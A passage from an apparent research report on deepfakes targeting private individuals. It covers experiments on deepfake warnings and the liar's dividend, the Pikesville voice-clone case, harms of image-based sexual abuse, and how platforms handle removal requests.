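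The groups were small (the 47.1% is 16 of 34 people), so the percentages are rough. More seriously, even the "unaltered" recording showed an actor playing a made-up official, so some participants who called Carter guilty may have meant only that he was guilty in the story. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that they cannot rule this out, though no participant's written explanation suggested it.

The experiments did not test a denial either. Their warning came before the video and seemed to come from the platform. A clerk's denial normally comes afterwards, from someone who would deny the video even if it were genuine, so it probably persuades fewer people than a platform's flag. On the other hand, the clerk's colleagues know the clerk, and nobody in the experiments knew John Carter. Until someone tests this, we can only guess which difference matters more.

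A larger pair of studies found a similar result with a fake accusation. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the United Kingdom. All participants read about a fictional hit-and-run, and about four in five then watched a deepfake of a woman who said she had recognised a local politician at the wheel. Half of the viewers first read a warning that the video "has been flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was likely false. In both experiments, the warned viewers thought the politician less guilty than the unwarned viewers did, but more guilty than people who had never seen the video did.

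The second experiment also varied how a voiceover introduced the witness, either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the unflattering introduction reduced the video's effect on guilt ratings by only about half, compared with an unwarned audience that heard the flattering introduction.

Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*, in which people go on using information after a clear and credible correction. One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in the story. If Whittaker did not drive the car, the viewer doesn't know who did and goes back to thinking it was him. In earlier research, corrections often eliminated the effect of false accusations on people's impressions of a person. Spearing and colleagues suspect their result differs because those studies used several vague descriptions of bad behaviour,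 while theirs used one concrete incident. If they are right, a denial should work fairly well against general slurs on the clerk's character and less well against a video of a particular envelope changing hands.

If the same explanation holds, a denial should work better when it comes with an alternative account, such as who made the fake and why. Spearing and colleagues propose testing this. They also think warnings may work better when the fake plainly contradicts what a well-known person has said or done before, which would give famous people another advantage.

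In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), participants frequently used labels to remember which statements were real and which came from deepfakes. But remembering that a statement is fake does not necessarily restore a viewer's opinion of the speaker. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which fact-checks of fake videos made viewers less likely to believe the footage but did nothing to repair the politicians' reputations. Viewers' bad feeling toward the politicians had largely faded by the end of the week anyway. Participants in an experiment hear no more about the video once they go home, but the clerk's colleagues may keep talking about it, so their bad feeling may last longer.

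### The Pikesville recording

A Maryland school principal's case shows what a prompt and accurate denial achieved outside the laboratory. In mid-January 2024, two teachers at Pikesville High School in Baltimore County received an email headed "Pikesville Principal — Disturbing Recording". The audio seemed to capture the principal, Eric Eiswert, complaining about Black students' test-taking and disparaging Jewish people. The clip appeared on social media about half an hour later, and one of the accounts that posted it, on Instagram, had 261,000 followers, according to *‘Life will never be the same’*, a court report for the Baltimore Banner (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025).

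Police interviewed Eiswert on 17 January, the day the clip began to spread widely. The charging documents, which WMAR quotes, describe him as "adamant that he has never thought or spoken those words". He told police that he believed someone had used AI and that he suspected the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien. Eiswert had recently discussed not renewing Darien's contract, so he could also suggest a motive.

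He was right on every point, but the school system immediately removed him as principal. Angry callers swamped the front desk, and staff said they felt unsafe. He received a message saying the world would be better if he were "on the other side of dirt", and Newsday reports that police patrolled his home. Public officials denounced the remarks, while people on social media argued over whether the voice was his, according to headlines in The Baltimore Banner at the time.

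The county police and an outside specialist cleared Eiswert's name. Catalin Grigoras, who directs the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver, found traces of AI-generated content in the clip and concluded that someone had then edited it and added background noise for realism. The police charged Darien on 25 April 2024 (Education Week, 2024), 99 days after the interview in which Eiswert had named him.

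Evidence of how Darien had made the recording took even longer to emerge. Investigators seized his phone but needed nine months to unlock it, so they cannot have read it before October 2024. They found that he had searched for "AI Voice Cloning", subscribed to a voice-cloning website and uploaded audio of a private conversation with Eiswert from 2023.

Darien entered an Alford plea on 28 April 2025, which means that he accepted that prosecutors could prove the case without admitting guilt. The plea covered a single misdemeanour, disturbing school operations, and the judge sentenced him to four months in jail. The original charges had included stalking and theft. So more than 15 months after the clip appeared, the conviction was for what it did to the school. Maryland legislators considered a bill that spring against using AI to impersonate people falsely, and did not pass it. (Darien has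 since pleaded guilty in a separate federal child exploitation case, which WCBM's *Former High School AD at center AI scandal pleads guilty* (2026) covers.)

Eiswert became principal of a middle school in the same county in June 2024, about five months after he lost his post. He sued the school system in January 2025. American School & University's *Baltimore County (Maryland) district sued over fabricated AI recording* (2025) summarises his complaint, which alleged that the clip drew millions of views within days, that the district removed him although it knew the recording was fabricated, and that it failed to correct the record after the truth came out. The parties settled later in 2025, so no court ruled on those claims, and The Baltimore Banner could not learn the terms. At Darien's sentencing, the judge said that Eiswert clearly had not made the recording and that a "good section of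 the community" would always see him differently.

Eiswert had a plausible suspect, detectives who came the same day, a forensic specialist found by the authorities, reporters who followed the story to the end, and lawyers. The police also had an obvious reason to act, since a large school was in uproar. Most private individuals, such as a clerk targeted by a fake that circulated among forty colleagues, could not count on this help. Still, Pikesville is one case, and it became famous because it went badly. Newspapers don't cover a principal's denial that everyone believes within hours, so cases like this cannot show how often denials fail.

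In a more recent account from Bangladesh, the target never got as far as a public denial. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) describes Riya, a pseudonym for a 23-year-old university student in Rajshahi who was prominent in several voluntary student organisations. Some of her peers put her face into sexually explicit images and passed them round student networks, and the images reached her friends and relatives. She came under pressure to resign from every organisation she belonged to, and her mother told her to give up her studies and leave campus.

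Riya considered going to the police but decided against it because she thought they would be unable to identify the culprits and feared that a complaint would bring press attention and provoke retaliation. Eiswert needed public attention to clear his name, but it would have harmed Riya further. Nobody can check her account against court records, as one can with the Pikesville case, but the researchers say they found similar patterns in their other interviews.

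### Harm that does not need belief

The largest set of interviews on sexual images points to harms that a denial would not repair. *'It's Torture for the Soul'* (McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) drew on interviews with 75 victims of image-based sexual abuse, 25 each in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. It describes five connected kinds of harm: the abuse broke up victims' relationships and their sense of themselves (social rupture), had no end point (constancy), left them under a standing threat (existential threat), cut them off from others (isolation) and narrowed what they felt free to do (constrained liberty).

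McGlynn and colleagues also distinguish the wrong from the harm. They argue that someone who makes or shares such an image without consent has already breached the victim's dignity and privacy, even if nothing else follows. Any further harm varies from one victim to another. If an office accepts that a picture of the clerk is fake, that may reduce the harm but does not undo the wrong.

These interviews are imperfect evidence about deepfakes. The definition covered altered images and threats, but also genuine photographs, for which there is nothing to deny. Participants volunteered, many through Facebook advertisements, and 89% were women. People who feel badly hurt are more likely to come forward, so the interviews show what the harm can be like, not how common it is. The fieldwork also predates today's nudifiers. Even so, constancy and standing threat arise largely because copies may still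 be circulating, and copies of a fake circulate as easily as copies of a photograph.

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) reports that victims feel humiliation, anxiety and a loss of control over their own image even when the material is entirely synthetic, but that it is not yet clear whether the trauma follows a distinct pattern. The paper also describes offenders who use AI to make new images of children whose real abuse others had already recorded. A denial could be worse than useless to these victims, since saying that one picture is fake invites questions about whether the others are real.

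*My body is not your Porn* (2026), a study of digital sexual violence in South Korea, covers automated bots that produce sexual images on request. Victims could not find out whether a bot had deleted their picture, stored it, reused it or added it to training data, so they may still fear unknown future harm even after a court has punished the person who requested the image.

In *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, Benn (2025) argues that an image can be "of us" in two ways, and that a deepfake can be of us in both. Benn concludes that anyone who uses a person, their likeness or their photograph to create pornography needs that person's consent. This counters the view that a fake nude is not a picture of the victim because no camera recorded her body. On that view, the wrong consists in misleading people about her, and a clear statement that the image is fake would put it right. If Benn is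 right, the image is still of her even though her body was never photographed, and proving it fake does not answer her complaint that it was made without her consent.

### Calling a genuine recording fake

The denials discussed so far were true, but a liar can also dismiss a real recording as fake. The benefit gained from such a false claim is called the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured it in *The Liar's Dividend*, using five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. They used real scandals in which four politicians, two from each main party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some participants read about the remark, and in two of the studies others watched it on video.

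Participants then saw a response that the researchers had written for the politician, though in four of the studies some saw none. Others saw a claim of misinformation, which either stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more or blamed the politician's opponents to rally supporters. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

Both kinds of claim worked against a written report, raising support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations respectively across the pooled studies. In the first study, about 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a claim of misinformation. Even people from the opposing party became slightly more supportive of the politician.

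The claims mostly failed against video. Appealing to uncertainty had no detectable effect in either video study. Attacking opponents had no detectable effect in 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022, just after national elections. Wording may explain part of the gap between text and video, because politicians confronted with text denied the story, while those confronted with video had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake.

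Viewers in these studies were not persuaded when someone in a video said that the video was a deepfake. This finding usually reassures people who worry about politicians escaping accountability, but it should worry the clerk, because a person framed by a real deepfake would make the same denial. Schiff and colleagues note that public figures who need to rebut actual deepfakes may find that there is "no truth-teller's dividend either". The inference is not conclusive, because the experiments concerned politicians, whom the public may expect to lie, and because convincing fakes have become far more common since 2022.

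In a further experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that a fact-check can remove the liar's dividend altogether, but a false deepfake label can help the accused, as the table above shows. When Clark and Lewandowsky wrongly flagged the unaltered recording of the official as a deepfake, the share who relied on it to judge him guilty dropped from 89.7% to 65.8%. An accused person who persuades a platform to label a genuine video a deepfake would therefore gain more than these politicians did from their own denials.

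When someone dismisses a real recording as fake, the burden of showing it is real falls on whoever relies on it. Schiff and colleagues mention Jim Fouts, an American mayor who called tapes of himself making derogatory remarks about women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. The press had a reason to have those tapes examined. But if a tenant records a landlord's threats, or a clerk records a manager's sexual remarks, and the other party says the recording is AI-generated, the tenant or clerk would need to find a forensic expert.

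The human-rights organisation WITNESS set up a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which gives journalists and fact-checkers free access to forensic specialists when they have a disputed clip. This suits footage of an election or a massacre, but a tenant would first have to interest a journalist, and a threat over unpaid rent is unlikely to be news. Eiswert's specialist came through a police investigation, which few tenants will get.

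Even people who find an expert may not get a clear answer. Spearing and colleagues point out that both humans and algorithms struggle to detect doctored media. Proving a recording genuine is harder in one respect than proving it fake, because a single trace of fabrication can expose a fake, but a recording with no detectable traces may still be a good fake.

### Whether growing scepticism will protect the clerk

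A reasonable objection to this pessimism is that people are learning. Once everyone knows that a teenager can fake a video confession in minutes, such videos will no longer count for much, and the clerk will be safe without having to say anything.

There is evidence for part of this. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the generic warning, a mild reminder that fakes exist, did not make people more likely to think the video was a deepfake. Yet it cut the average guilt rating for the deepfake from 2.14 to 0.73, nearly as large a drop as the specific warning achieved. Viewers became more cautious about condemning someone, which is what the clerk would want.

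The same reminder also lowered the guilt rating for the unaltered recording, from 2.18 to 1.49. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings for this reason, and *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* cites earlier work in which warnings led participants to assume that every video was fake. Private individuals sometimes need to have a real recording believed, so the scepticism that helps the clerk against a fake bribery video would hurt a clerk who has recorded a manager's harassment.

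Scepticism also did not protect Eiswert, who lost his post and received threats even though much of the argument in Pikesville was about whether the recording was authentic. Institutions often act before they know what is true, because an employer takes a risk by keeping a possible racist in charge of a school and can avoid it by suspending him. An employer who doubted the clerk's video might likewise suspend the clerk while looking into it.

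Scepticism would not protect people depicted in sexual fabrications, because the harm does not depend on viewers believing the images are real. Scepticism might slightly weaken an extortionist's threat if the victim mainly fears that people will think the pictures are genuine.

Finally, doubt about recordings does not affect everyone equally. When video no longer settles a dispute, people have to decide whom to trust. Schiff and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may lead people to see politicians as more reliable than the news media. This could explain why the claim that nobody can know the truth won support across party lines. If the clerk and a senior manager each called the other's recording fake, their colleagues would probably rely on rank and reputation, and the manager has more of both.

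## Reporting a fabrication to a platform

A fabrication stays online until the poster deletes it or the company hosting it takes it down, whether or not people believe a denial. Suppose someone has run the payroll clerk's staff photograph through a nudifier and posted the result. The clerk has no lawyer and knows nobody at the platform, so the only option left is the public reporting form.

Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, give the closest account of what happens next. They interviewed 13 American adults who had tried to report intimate images of themselves, five of whom had been minors at the time. The incidents date from 2011 to 2024, and platforms have had a federal duty to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request only since 19 May 2026. The cases described in detail began with real photographs, not AI-made ones. The study left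 out people who never started a report, so it cannot show how often reporting fails, only where in the process. Umbach and colleagues' much larger ten-country survey found that victims who took some action more often called it unhelpful than helpful.

### Finding the item and the form

A report normally needs a link, but the clerk may have only a colleague's description or a screenshot. Reddit does not accept screenshots as evidence from people without an account, according to Harlan and colleagues, so the clerk would have to ask the colleague where the picture was. *How To Report & Remove Non-Consensual Intimate Images (NCII) Online*, a guide from the American sexual-violence charity RAINN, advises victims to save evidence first. One person Li and colleagues interviewed had deleted abusive Discord messages because she found them hard to look at, and then could not report them. On Reddit,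 after she blocked and unblocked the man threatening her, she could no longer report him.

These failures do not appear in a platform's statistics because the platform receives no report. Reviewers could look at the time between each upload and the first report if they have access to the company's records, or ask a helpline how its callers found out about the fabrication if they don't.

Victims also have trouble finding the reporting form. A review by Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, found that advertisements for paid removal services can push official forms down the search results, according to Indicator, a news outlet that covers online deception. The law firm WilmerHale's briefing *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026) explains that platforms covered by the Act must now give "clear and conspicuous notice" of how to file a request. A reviewer can test whether the notice is clear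 by timing how long someone unfamiliar with the service takes to find the right form on a phone.

Some sites offer no formal way to request removal. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes one that, as far as the researchers could tell, also ignores both copyright and Take It Down notices. The clerk could still ask search engines to drop the page from their results (*de-indexing*), but the page itself would stay up.

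On the form, the clerk has to describe the abuse in the platform's terms. De Angeli, Falduti and colleagues (2023) examined 45 platforms in *Reporting non-consensual pornography* and found three designs: an empty text box, a menu with a correct option, and a menu without one. Falduti and Radu (2025) write in *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* that volunteers who simulated a report froze at the empty box. They propose a chatbot that drafts the report, but only three legal experts have tried it, and no victims.

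Reporting menus can also mislead. Snapchat's option "They leaked/are threatening to leak my nudes" does not fit a clerk who never had any nudes. One interviewee, whose stolen photographs appeared on an impostor's Instagram account, searched online for whether a complaint of impersonation, harassment or inappropriate content would be most effective. A reviewer can test a menu by giving ten people a short written description of a typical case and asking which category they would pick. If their answers vary widely, the menu is at fault.

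The bribery video from earlier sections is harder to report, because the new forms are for intimate images. YouTube accepts complaints about AI-made deepfakes through its privacy process, but on other platforms the clerk may have to report the video as harassment or impersonation and hope that a moderator agrees.

### Accounts, identity and links

Indicator checked the reporting routes of 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026. It found some way to report synthetic NCII on every service except Apple's App Store, where users could report an app for pornography but had no specific option. On five of the 16, including Apple, Bluesky, Roblox and Twitch, it found no working form for people without an account. Roblox and one other of the five said they would open a route on 19 May, so the list may since have shortened.

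A victim who has no account and does not find a reporting form outside the app must join the service that hosts the picture, accept its terms and give it personal data. Harlan and colleagues found a way to report without an account on all seven services they studied, but some services discouraged its use. Google prompted people to sign in "for faster, more accurate help", and Snapchat warned that leaving out a username could limit its investigation. Checking whether a service accepts reports without an account takes only a private browser window on a device that has never logged in to it.

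In 2024, X's form for reporting non-consensual nudity required an official identity document (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*). That excludes people who have no such document, and others will not want to send one to the company that is showing their picture. A victim in the interview study worried that hackers might steal the images submitted to Google as proof. A reviewer should list every compulsory field, ask whether the platform needs it to make a decision, and check whether a parent or helpline can file on the victim's behalf.

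The form then asks for the address of each item. Before their main test on X, Li and colleagues found that reporting one copy of an image did not bring down a duplicate, even when the same account had posted both. Some interviewees searched through dozens of pages of other victims' images to find their own. A form that accepts only one link at a time multiplies the work of reporting, and a reviewer can spot that limit in seconds.

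### Waiting, appealing and starting again

None of the seven services that Harlan and colleagues studied gave a clear timeline or a way to ask questions about a pending report. They cite a 2022 study by Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, in which more than half of the people who reported intimate image abuse got no reply. Without a dated confirmation, it is also hard for a victim to show when the 48 hours for removal began. Since September, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the duty, has told Americans to complain to it if the deadline passes without removal (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

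X and TikTok stated that a reported item would disappear from the reporter's feed but stay visible to everyone else, so the clerk could easily think the picture had been removed. A reviewer must check from a different account or while logged out.

One woman in the interview study said Tumblr left her picture up for two weeks, and that people had copied it to other sites by then. Another said Instagram found no violation in accounts that used her nude photograph as a profile picture. An appeal would matter after a refusal like this, but Harlan and colleagues note that the Take It Down Act requires no standard appeals process. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* makes the same complaint on behalf of users whose posts a platform has wrongly removed. A reviewer can judge an appeals process by the refusal message, which ought to name the rule applied and explain how to reach a human.

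In practice, victims appeal by pressuring the platform. One interviewee reported an impostor account every day until it came down, and asked 10 or 15 friends to report it too. That works for an impostor account that shows no nudity, but few people want to send friends to look at a fake nude. Platforms were far more responsive to lawyers, though only a few of the 13 interviewees could call on one. Even so, one woman's lawyer needed almost seven weeks and lawsuits in more than one state to learn from Instagram who had sent messages about her.

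Reporting can also backfire. Discord moderators banned a teenager for "teen self-endangerment" after she reported a man for soliciting sexual images. She later told only part of her story on Reddit because she feared another ban.

A successful removal may not last. One victim filled in Google's form four to six times because the websites kept putting the photographs back, sometimes within a day. Matching software can catch identical copies, but someone with a nudifier can make a new picture that doesn't match. Counting how often one victim has to report the same abuse would expose this failure, whereas a platform's total of completed removals would hide it or even make it look like success.

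### Fifty invented nudes on X

The interviews cannot show whether a platform is generally slow or the victims interviewed were unlucky. Li, Zhang and their co-authors tried to find out in 2024 with a controlled test on X. They used an image model to make nude pictures of five fictional women, then ran facial-recognition and reverse-image searches to check that the faces matched no real person. Ten new accounts each posted all five pictures, making 50 posts captioned only with hashtags such as "#porn".

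The researchers then reported the posts in the name of the invented women. They reported 25 posts from five of the accounts as non-consensual nudity under X's policy, and a week later reported the 25 from the other accounts as copyright infringements. Both messages said that the writer did not consent to the picture being online and asked X to remove it immediately. The copyright version also claimed ownership and included the required legal statements, because X had asked for more information when the researchers tried a shorter version.

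Within 25 hours, X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright infringement. The fastest removal took about 13 hours, and the average was 20.3 hours. X also temporarily suspended all five accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the 25 pictures reported as non-consensual nudity during the 21 days the researchers watched, and it took no action against the accounts that had posted those pictures.

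Low view counts do not explain the gap. The pictures averaged about eight views each, so X might have ranked them as unimportant, but the copyright group had slightly fewer views than the other. Chance does not explain the gap either. X handled the copyright reports about each woman within minutes of each other, so the 25 reports may amount to only five separate decisions. Even so, the result would be five removals out of five against none out of five. If five removals had fallen at random among ten decisions, the probability that all five were in the copyright group would be 1 in 252.

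Li told Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, that "X responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies". That is the most plausible reading, but the two routes differed in wording as well as legal force, and different staff or software may have handled the reports. The nudity form also required official ID, and the paper does not explain how women who did not exist could meet that requirement. If X ignored the reports for lack of ID, real victims who sent ID might have had more success.

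The test also predates the federal duty, and X has since added an option to report content under the Take It Down Act. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test since May 2026. The audit is good evidence that X's voluntary process failed in 2024, but it doesn't show how X would respond to a victim's report now.

### Why a copyright notice works, and for whom

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law, the owner of a photograph can send a platform a notice that identifies the work, links to the unauthorised copy and gives contact details. The sender must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and must declare under penalty of perjury that they are the owner or act for the owner. A platform that then removes the copy promptly is protected from damages for its user's infringement. If it ignores the notice, it risks a lawsuit, and section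 230 does not shield it from copyright claims.

Copyright normally belongs to whoever took the picture, not to the person in it, so someone whose former partner posts her selfie can send a copyright notice. The clerk's staff photograph probably belongs to the employer or the photographer, and the clerk would have to persuade one of them to send the notice. If the source was a selfie, the clerk could argue that the fake copies it, but the argument weakens as less of the original remains. An image model that has learned a face from several photographs may reproduce none of them. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim of ownership can be liable for the other side's costs.

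When someone sends a notice, X also gives their name, email address and street address to the user who posted the picture. In the audit, all five suspended accounts received these details by email. A victim whose harasser does not know where she lives would be giving him her address. An agent or lawyer can send the notice instead, but many victims cannot afford one. The user can also contest the notice, and the platform may then restore the picture after about two weeks unless the owner has gone to court.

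One interviewee who had used the copyright process thought a person should only have to declare that they are in the picture and did not consent. The Take It Down Act moves towards that for intimate images, including fabricated ones. A victim of the bribery video who does not own the source footage has no comparable federal notice to send.

### Groups the victim cannot see

Everything so far assumes that the victim can access the item. Indicator points out that much synthetic NCII circulates in private groups, through messages that disappear after a set time. If the clerk's colleagues share the fake in a group chat, the clerk cannot open it, copy a link or show a moderator what was there. A member of the group could report it, but in a chat of twelve people the others might guess who did.

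In an end-to-end encrypted chat, the company cannot read the messages, so it depends on a member to report them. Harlan and colleagues report that Instagram decided in 2026 to remove this encryption from its messages. The change lets Instagram examine and remove more material, but some advocates object to the loss of privacy that people escaping abusive partners may need.

The number of reports from private groups is a very poor measure of how much abuse happens in them. A reviewer can instead check whether the rules let someone outside a group report it by name or invitation link, and whether a recipient can still report a message after it has disappeared. The quickest help may come from a person with authority inside the group. A teenager in the interview study sent screenshots to the moderator of her Discord server, who was also a teenager, and within a few hours the moderator removed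 the man who was threatening her.

### Auditing a reporting process

Most of the failures above are visible without posting anything. A reviewer could proceed as follows.

1. Go through the process on a phone and a computer, both logged in and logged out, and stop before submitting. *Reporting Revenge Porn* (2021) used the same division between users and outsiders, since a victim may not use the service that hosts the image. Record every screen and compulsory field, and repeat on other days.
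2. Ask a helpline to invite people who are already reporting to share their dates and outcomes, without sharing the images. Li and colleagues had a consultant with crisis-counselling training in every interview and let participants comment on a draft.
3. Post test images only if the first two steps cannot answer the question. Use invented faces that match nobody, or, for a non-sexual fabrication, a harmless clip of a volunteer. Avoid services where unpaid moderators would have to look at the images, keep the audience tiny, and set a date for deletion.
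4. Get ethical and legal advice first. The university's review board classed the X audit as "not regulated" because it involved no human subjects, so the board's answer settled little. The audit's copyright notices also made declarations under penalty of perjury in the names of people who did not exist.
5. Decide in advance what counts as removal, change one thing at a time, and check the result from an account that did not file the report.

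The X audit shows how much a small sample can establish. If a platform removes none of 25 independently reported images, its true removal rate is probably below about 11%, at 95% confidence. If the platform made only five independent decisions across those 25 reports, the limit rises to about 45%. A reviewer should therefore spread the reports over many faces and days, because repeated reports of the same face may add little information.

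A small sample can show that a reporting process does not work at all, but it is unlikely to reveal unequal treatment. Suppose a platform removes 80% of the images that public figures report and 60% of those that private individuals report. A test would need about 80 reports from each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. Posting 160 fake nudes for a test would be hard to justify, but a few busy helplines could collect that many real cases with the consent of the people depicted.

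## How fast platforms respond, and to whom

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how quickly platforms act on similar reports about public figures and private individuals. Comparing a few hundred such reports, half about each group, would be the direct way to learn whether platforms act sooner for famous people. The available evidence consists of a handful of cases involving well-known women and some large sets of removal times that do not record how well known anyone was.

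Response time is the time between a report and the removal. The total delay also includes the time a fabrication was online before the victim found and reported it, and fame may shorten that earlier period more than it shortens the response time.

### Twenty-six members of Congress

The American Sunlight Project, a think tank that studies disinformation, searched deepfake websites for members of the US Congress and published the results in December 2024. Its summary, *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress*, reports 35,239 mentions of 26 members, 25 of them women. That is nearly one in six of the women in Congress, compared with one man in 386. The researchers built a custom search engine and searched 11 well-known sites for first and last names, abbreviations and nicknames, according to The Markup's *1 in 6 Congresswomen Targeted by AI-Generated Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*.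 Younger members were more likely to be targets, but party and home state made no difference.

The researchers then contacted the offices of all 26 members. In less than 48 hours, the content depicting 14 of them was gone, according to The Hill's *Dozens of lawmakers victims of sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024). For nine others, it was entirely or mostly gone, but traces remained on landing pages or search result pages. Content depicting the other three apparently stayed largely in place.

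The researchers wrote that the episode "highlights a large disparity of privilege" between members and ordinary women, and that people without a member's resources would be highly unlikely to get such a rapid response by filing a request themselves. They also wrote that the removal "may be coincidental", because they did not know what had caused it. Members' offices might have sent legal letters or copyright claims, or someone else might have contacted the sites.

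The study had no control groups. If the researchers had delayed telling half of the members, they could have seen whether the notifications led to the removals. To see whether status mattered, they would also have had to notify private women on the same 11 sites in the same way and count how many got their images removed. Without that second group, the contrast with ordinary women is an informed guess.

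The notifications probably did prompt the removals, since it would be an odd coincidence for material on 14 members of Congress to disappear within two days of them. One site owner could have removed material on several members at once, however, so there may have been far fewer than 14 separate decisions. The owners may also have been less worried about lawyers than about antagonising legislators. The Senate had passed the Take It Down Act, which criminalises such images, only the week before, and the targets were about to vote on the sites' business, a form of influence that very few victims have.

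The members also had help discovering the images, because researchers had a list of their names and a reason to search for them. A payroll clerk would not be on such a list. Nina Jankowicz, who founded the project, learned of deepfakes of herself in 2023 through a Google Alert, which is free but works only if the page gives the victim's name.

### Two AI nudes on Meta's platforms

Companies sometimes treat two famous people differently. For example, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, decided two cases together in *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024). One image resembled an Indian public figure and the other an American one. The Board did not publish either name.

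The Indian image appeared on an Instagram account that posted only AI-made pictures of Indian women. A user reported it as pornography. Nobody at Meta reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it automatically. The user appealed, and the system closed the appeal as well. Meta removed the picture only after the user went to the Board and the Board took up the case.

The American image showed a man groping the nude figure, and a user posted it to a Facebook group for AI creations. Meta's software removed it automatically because another user had already posted an identical picture. Company specialists had reviewed that earlier copy, decided that it broke the rules and added it to a *Media Matching Service bank*. The bank stores digital fingerprints of forbidden images, and the software deletes any upload that matches one. The fast removal was therefore of a later copy, and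 the decision gives no figure for how long the first had been online.

When the Board asked why Meta had added only one of the images to its banks, the company replied that media reports had alerted it to the spread of the American picture, and that there had been none about the Indian one. Both women were public figures, so the difference came from press coverage that Meta noticed, not from fame alone. The company adds images to these banks sparingly because a mistaken entry would delete innocent posts everywhere, and it treated news stories as evidence that an entry was justified.

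The two images also broke different rules, which may have affected Meta's response. The American one broke the general nudity rule because it showed someone squeezing a breast. The Indian one did not, since the rule at the time covered nude buttocks only in close-up. It broke only a ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop", which Meta had filed under bullying and harassment. An Indian charity that helps victims get such images removed told the Board it had never heard of that ban. Meta's software closes an unreviewed report only if it does not detect a high likelihood of a violation, and it may have been worse at detecting breaches of the obscure rule. One image from each country is too few to separate this explanation from the effect of press coverage.

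The Board was concerned about relying on media reports because private individuals seldom get press coverage. Under that approach, Meta would have had no signal that a fake nude of the clerk belonged in the bank. The Board recommended that Meta treat signs that an image is AI-generated as evidence that the person in it did not consent, a test that works equally well for private individuals.

### When the famous person is the one posting

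An account holder's status can also delay the removal of a post. Meta's *cross-check* programme gave posts by selected accounts, including those of politicians, celebrities and business partners, extra human review before moderators could take them down. The Wall Street Journal revealed the programme's scale in 2021 and described a 2019 case in which a famous footballer posted nude pictures of a woman who had accused him of rape, an accusation he denied. Cross-check kept moderators from deleting the post for more than a day, and tens of millions of people saw it. Meta's Oversight Board criticised the programme in 2022 for leaving harmful posts online for days while they awaited review. Meta promised changes the following year.

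Cross-check protected the person who posted an image, not the person shown in it, so it cannot explain why Meta acted quickly on the image of the American public figure. But if someone with a protected account had shared the bribery video, the clerk's report would have taken longer to succeed than a report about the same video on an ordinary account.

### What a paid service achieves

The media personality Paris Hilton (2026) writes in *Taking down my deepfakes isn't enough*, a November opinion article in Newsweek, that she has identified more than 105,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of herself with the help of the technology company Loti, and that more than 74,000 have come down. That is about 70%, which leaves some 31,000 online.

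Hilton is Loti's chief advocacy officer, and the article mentions the company's new consumer app, so she has an interest in presenting the service as effective. The figures are evidence of scale but not of speed, because she does not say how long the removals took or how many images came back.

If finding and reporting one image took ten minutes, 105,000 images would take more than eight years of full-time work, so nobody could do this alone. Private individuals will rarely face so many fakes, but even with her money and fame, Hilton did not get everything removed. She concludes that victims should not have to do this work at all, and she wants Congress to let them sue the people who make and distribute the images.

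### Websites and search engines

The most detailed measurements of removal times come from copyright notices. In *A Law of One's Own*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 1,564 requests about non-consensual intimate images from Lumen, a Harvard archive to which Google and some other companies send the removal requests they receive. The requests listed 70,502 web addresses. The researchers checked daily for four weeks whether each monitored page was still online and whether Google still listed it. Some requests were already four weeks old at the start, so the data cover up to 61 days after a report.

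The study used *survival analysis*, a method from medical statistics, to estimate what share of reported pages was still online on each day. The method can include pages that were still online when the study ended. The table gives the share of reported pages that had gone.

| Requests and time since the report | Gone from the website | Gone from Google's results |
|---|---|---|
| All requests, 48 hours | 4.0% | 10.3% |
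| Commercial requests, 7 days | About 6.5% | 31% |
| Non-commercial requests, 7 days | At least 36% | 87% |
| All requests, 61 days | 47.3% | 99.96% |

Google took a median of 11.4 days to delist a page. More than half of the pages were still on their websites when the study ended.

Commercial requests came from performers, or their representatives, who wanted to stop others copying material the performers sell. Non-commercial requests concerned private images shared or recorded without consent. Websites and Google acted faster on the non-commercial requests, although performers often have agents who file in bulk. This is some evidence that professional help doesn't always speed up removal, but it rests on only 50 non-commercial requests. The share of pages in those requests that were still online fell from 95% to 64% in a single day, which suggests that a few sites or requests account for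 much of the difference.

The 4% figure is also hard to interpret, because most of the requests in the archive went to Google and the researchers had no record of whether the victims had also written to the websites. Some sites may have left the pages up because nobody had asked them to remove anything. Other victims may have turned to Google only after a website refused, which would overrepresent uncooperative sites in the sample. The 48-hour figure for Google is more reliable because Google did receive the requests.

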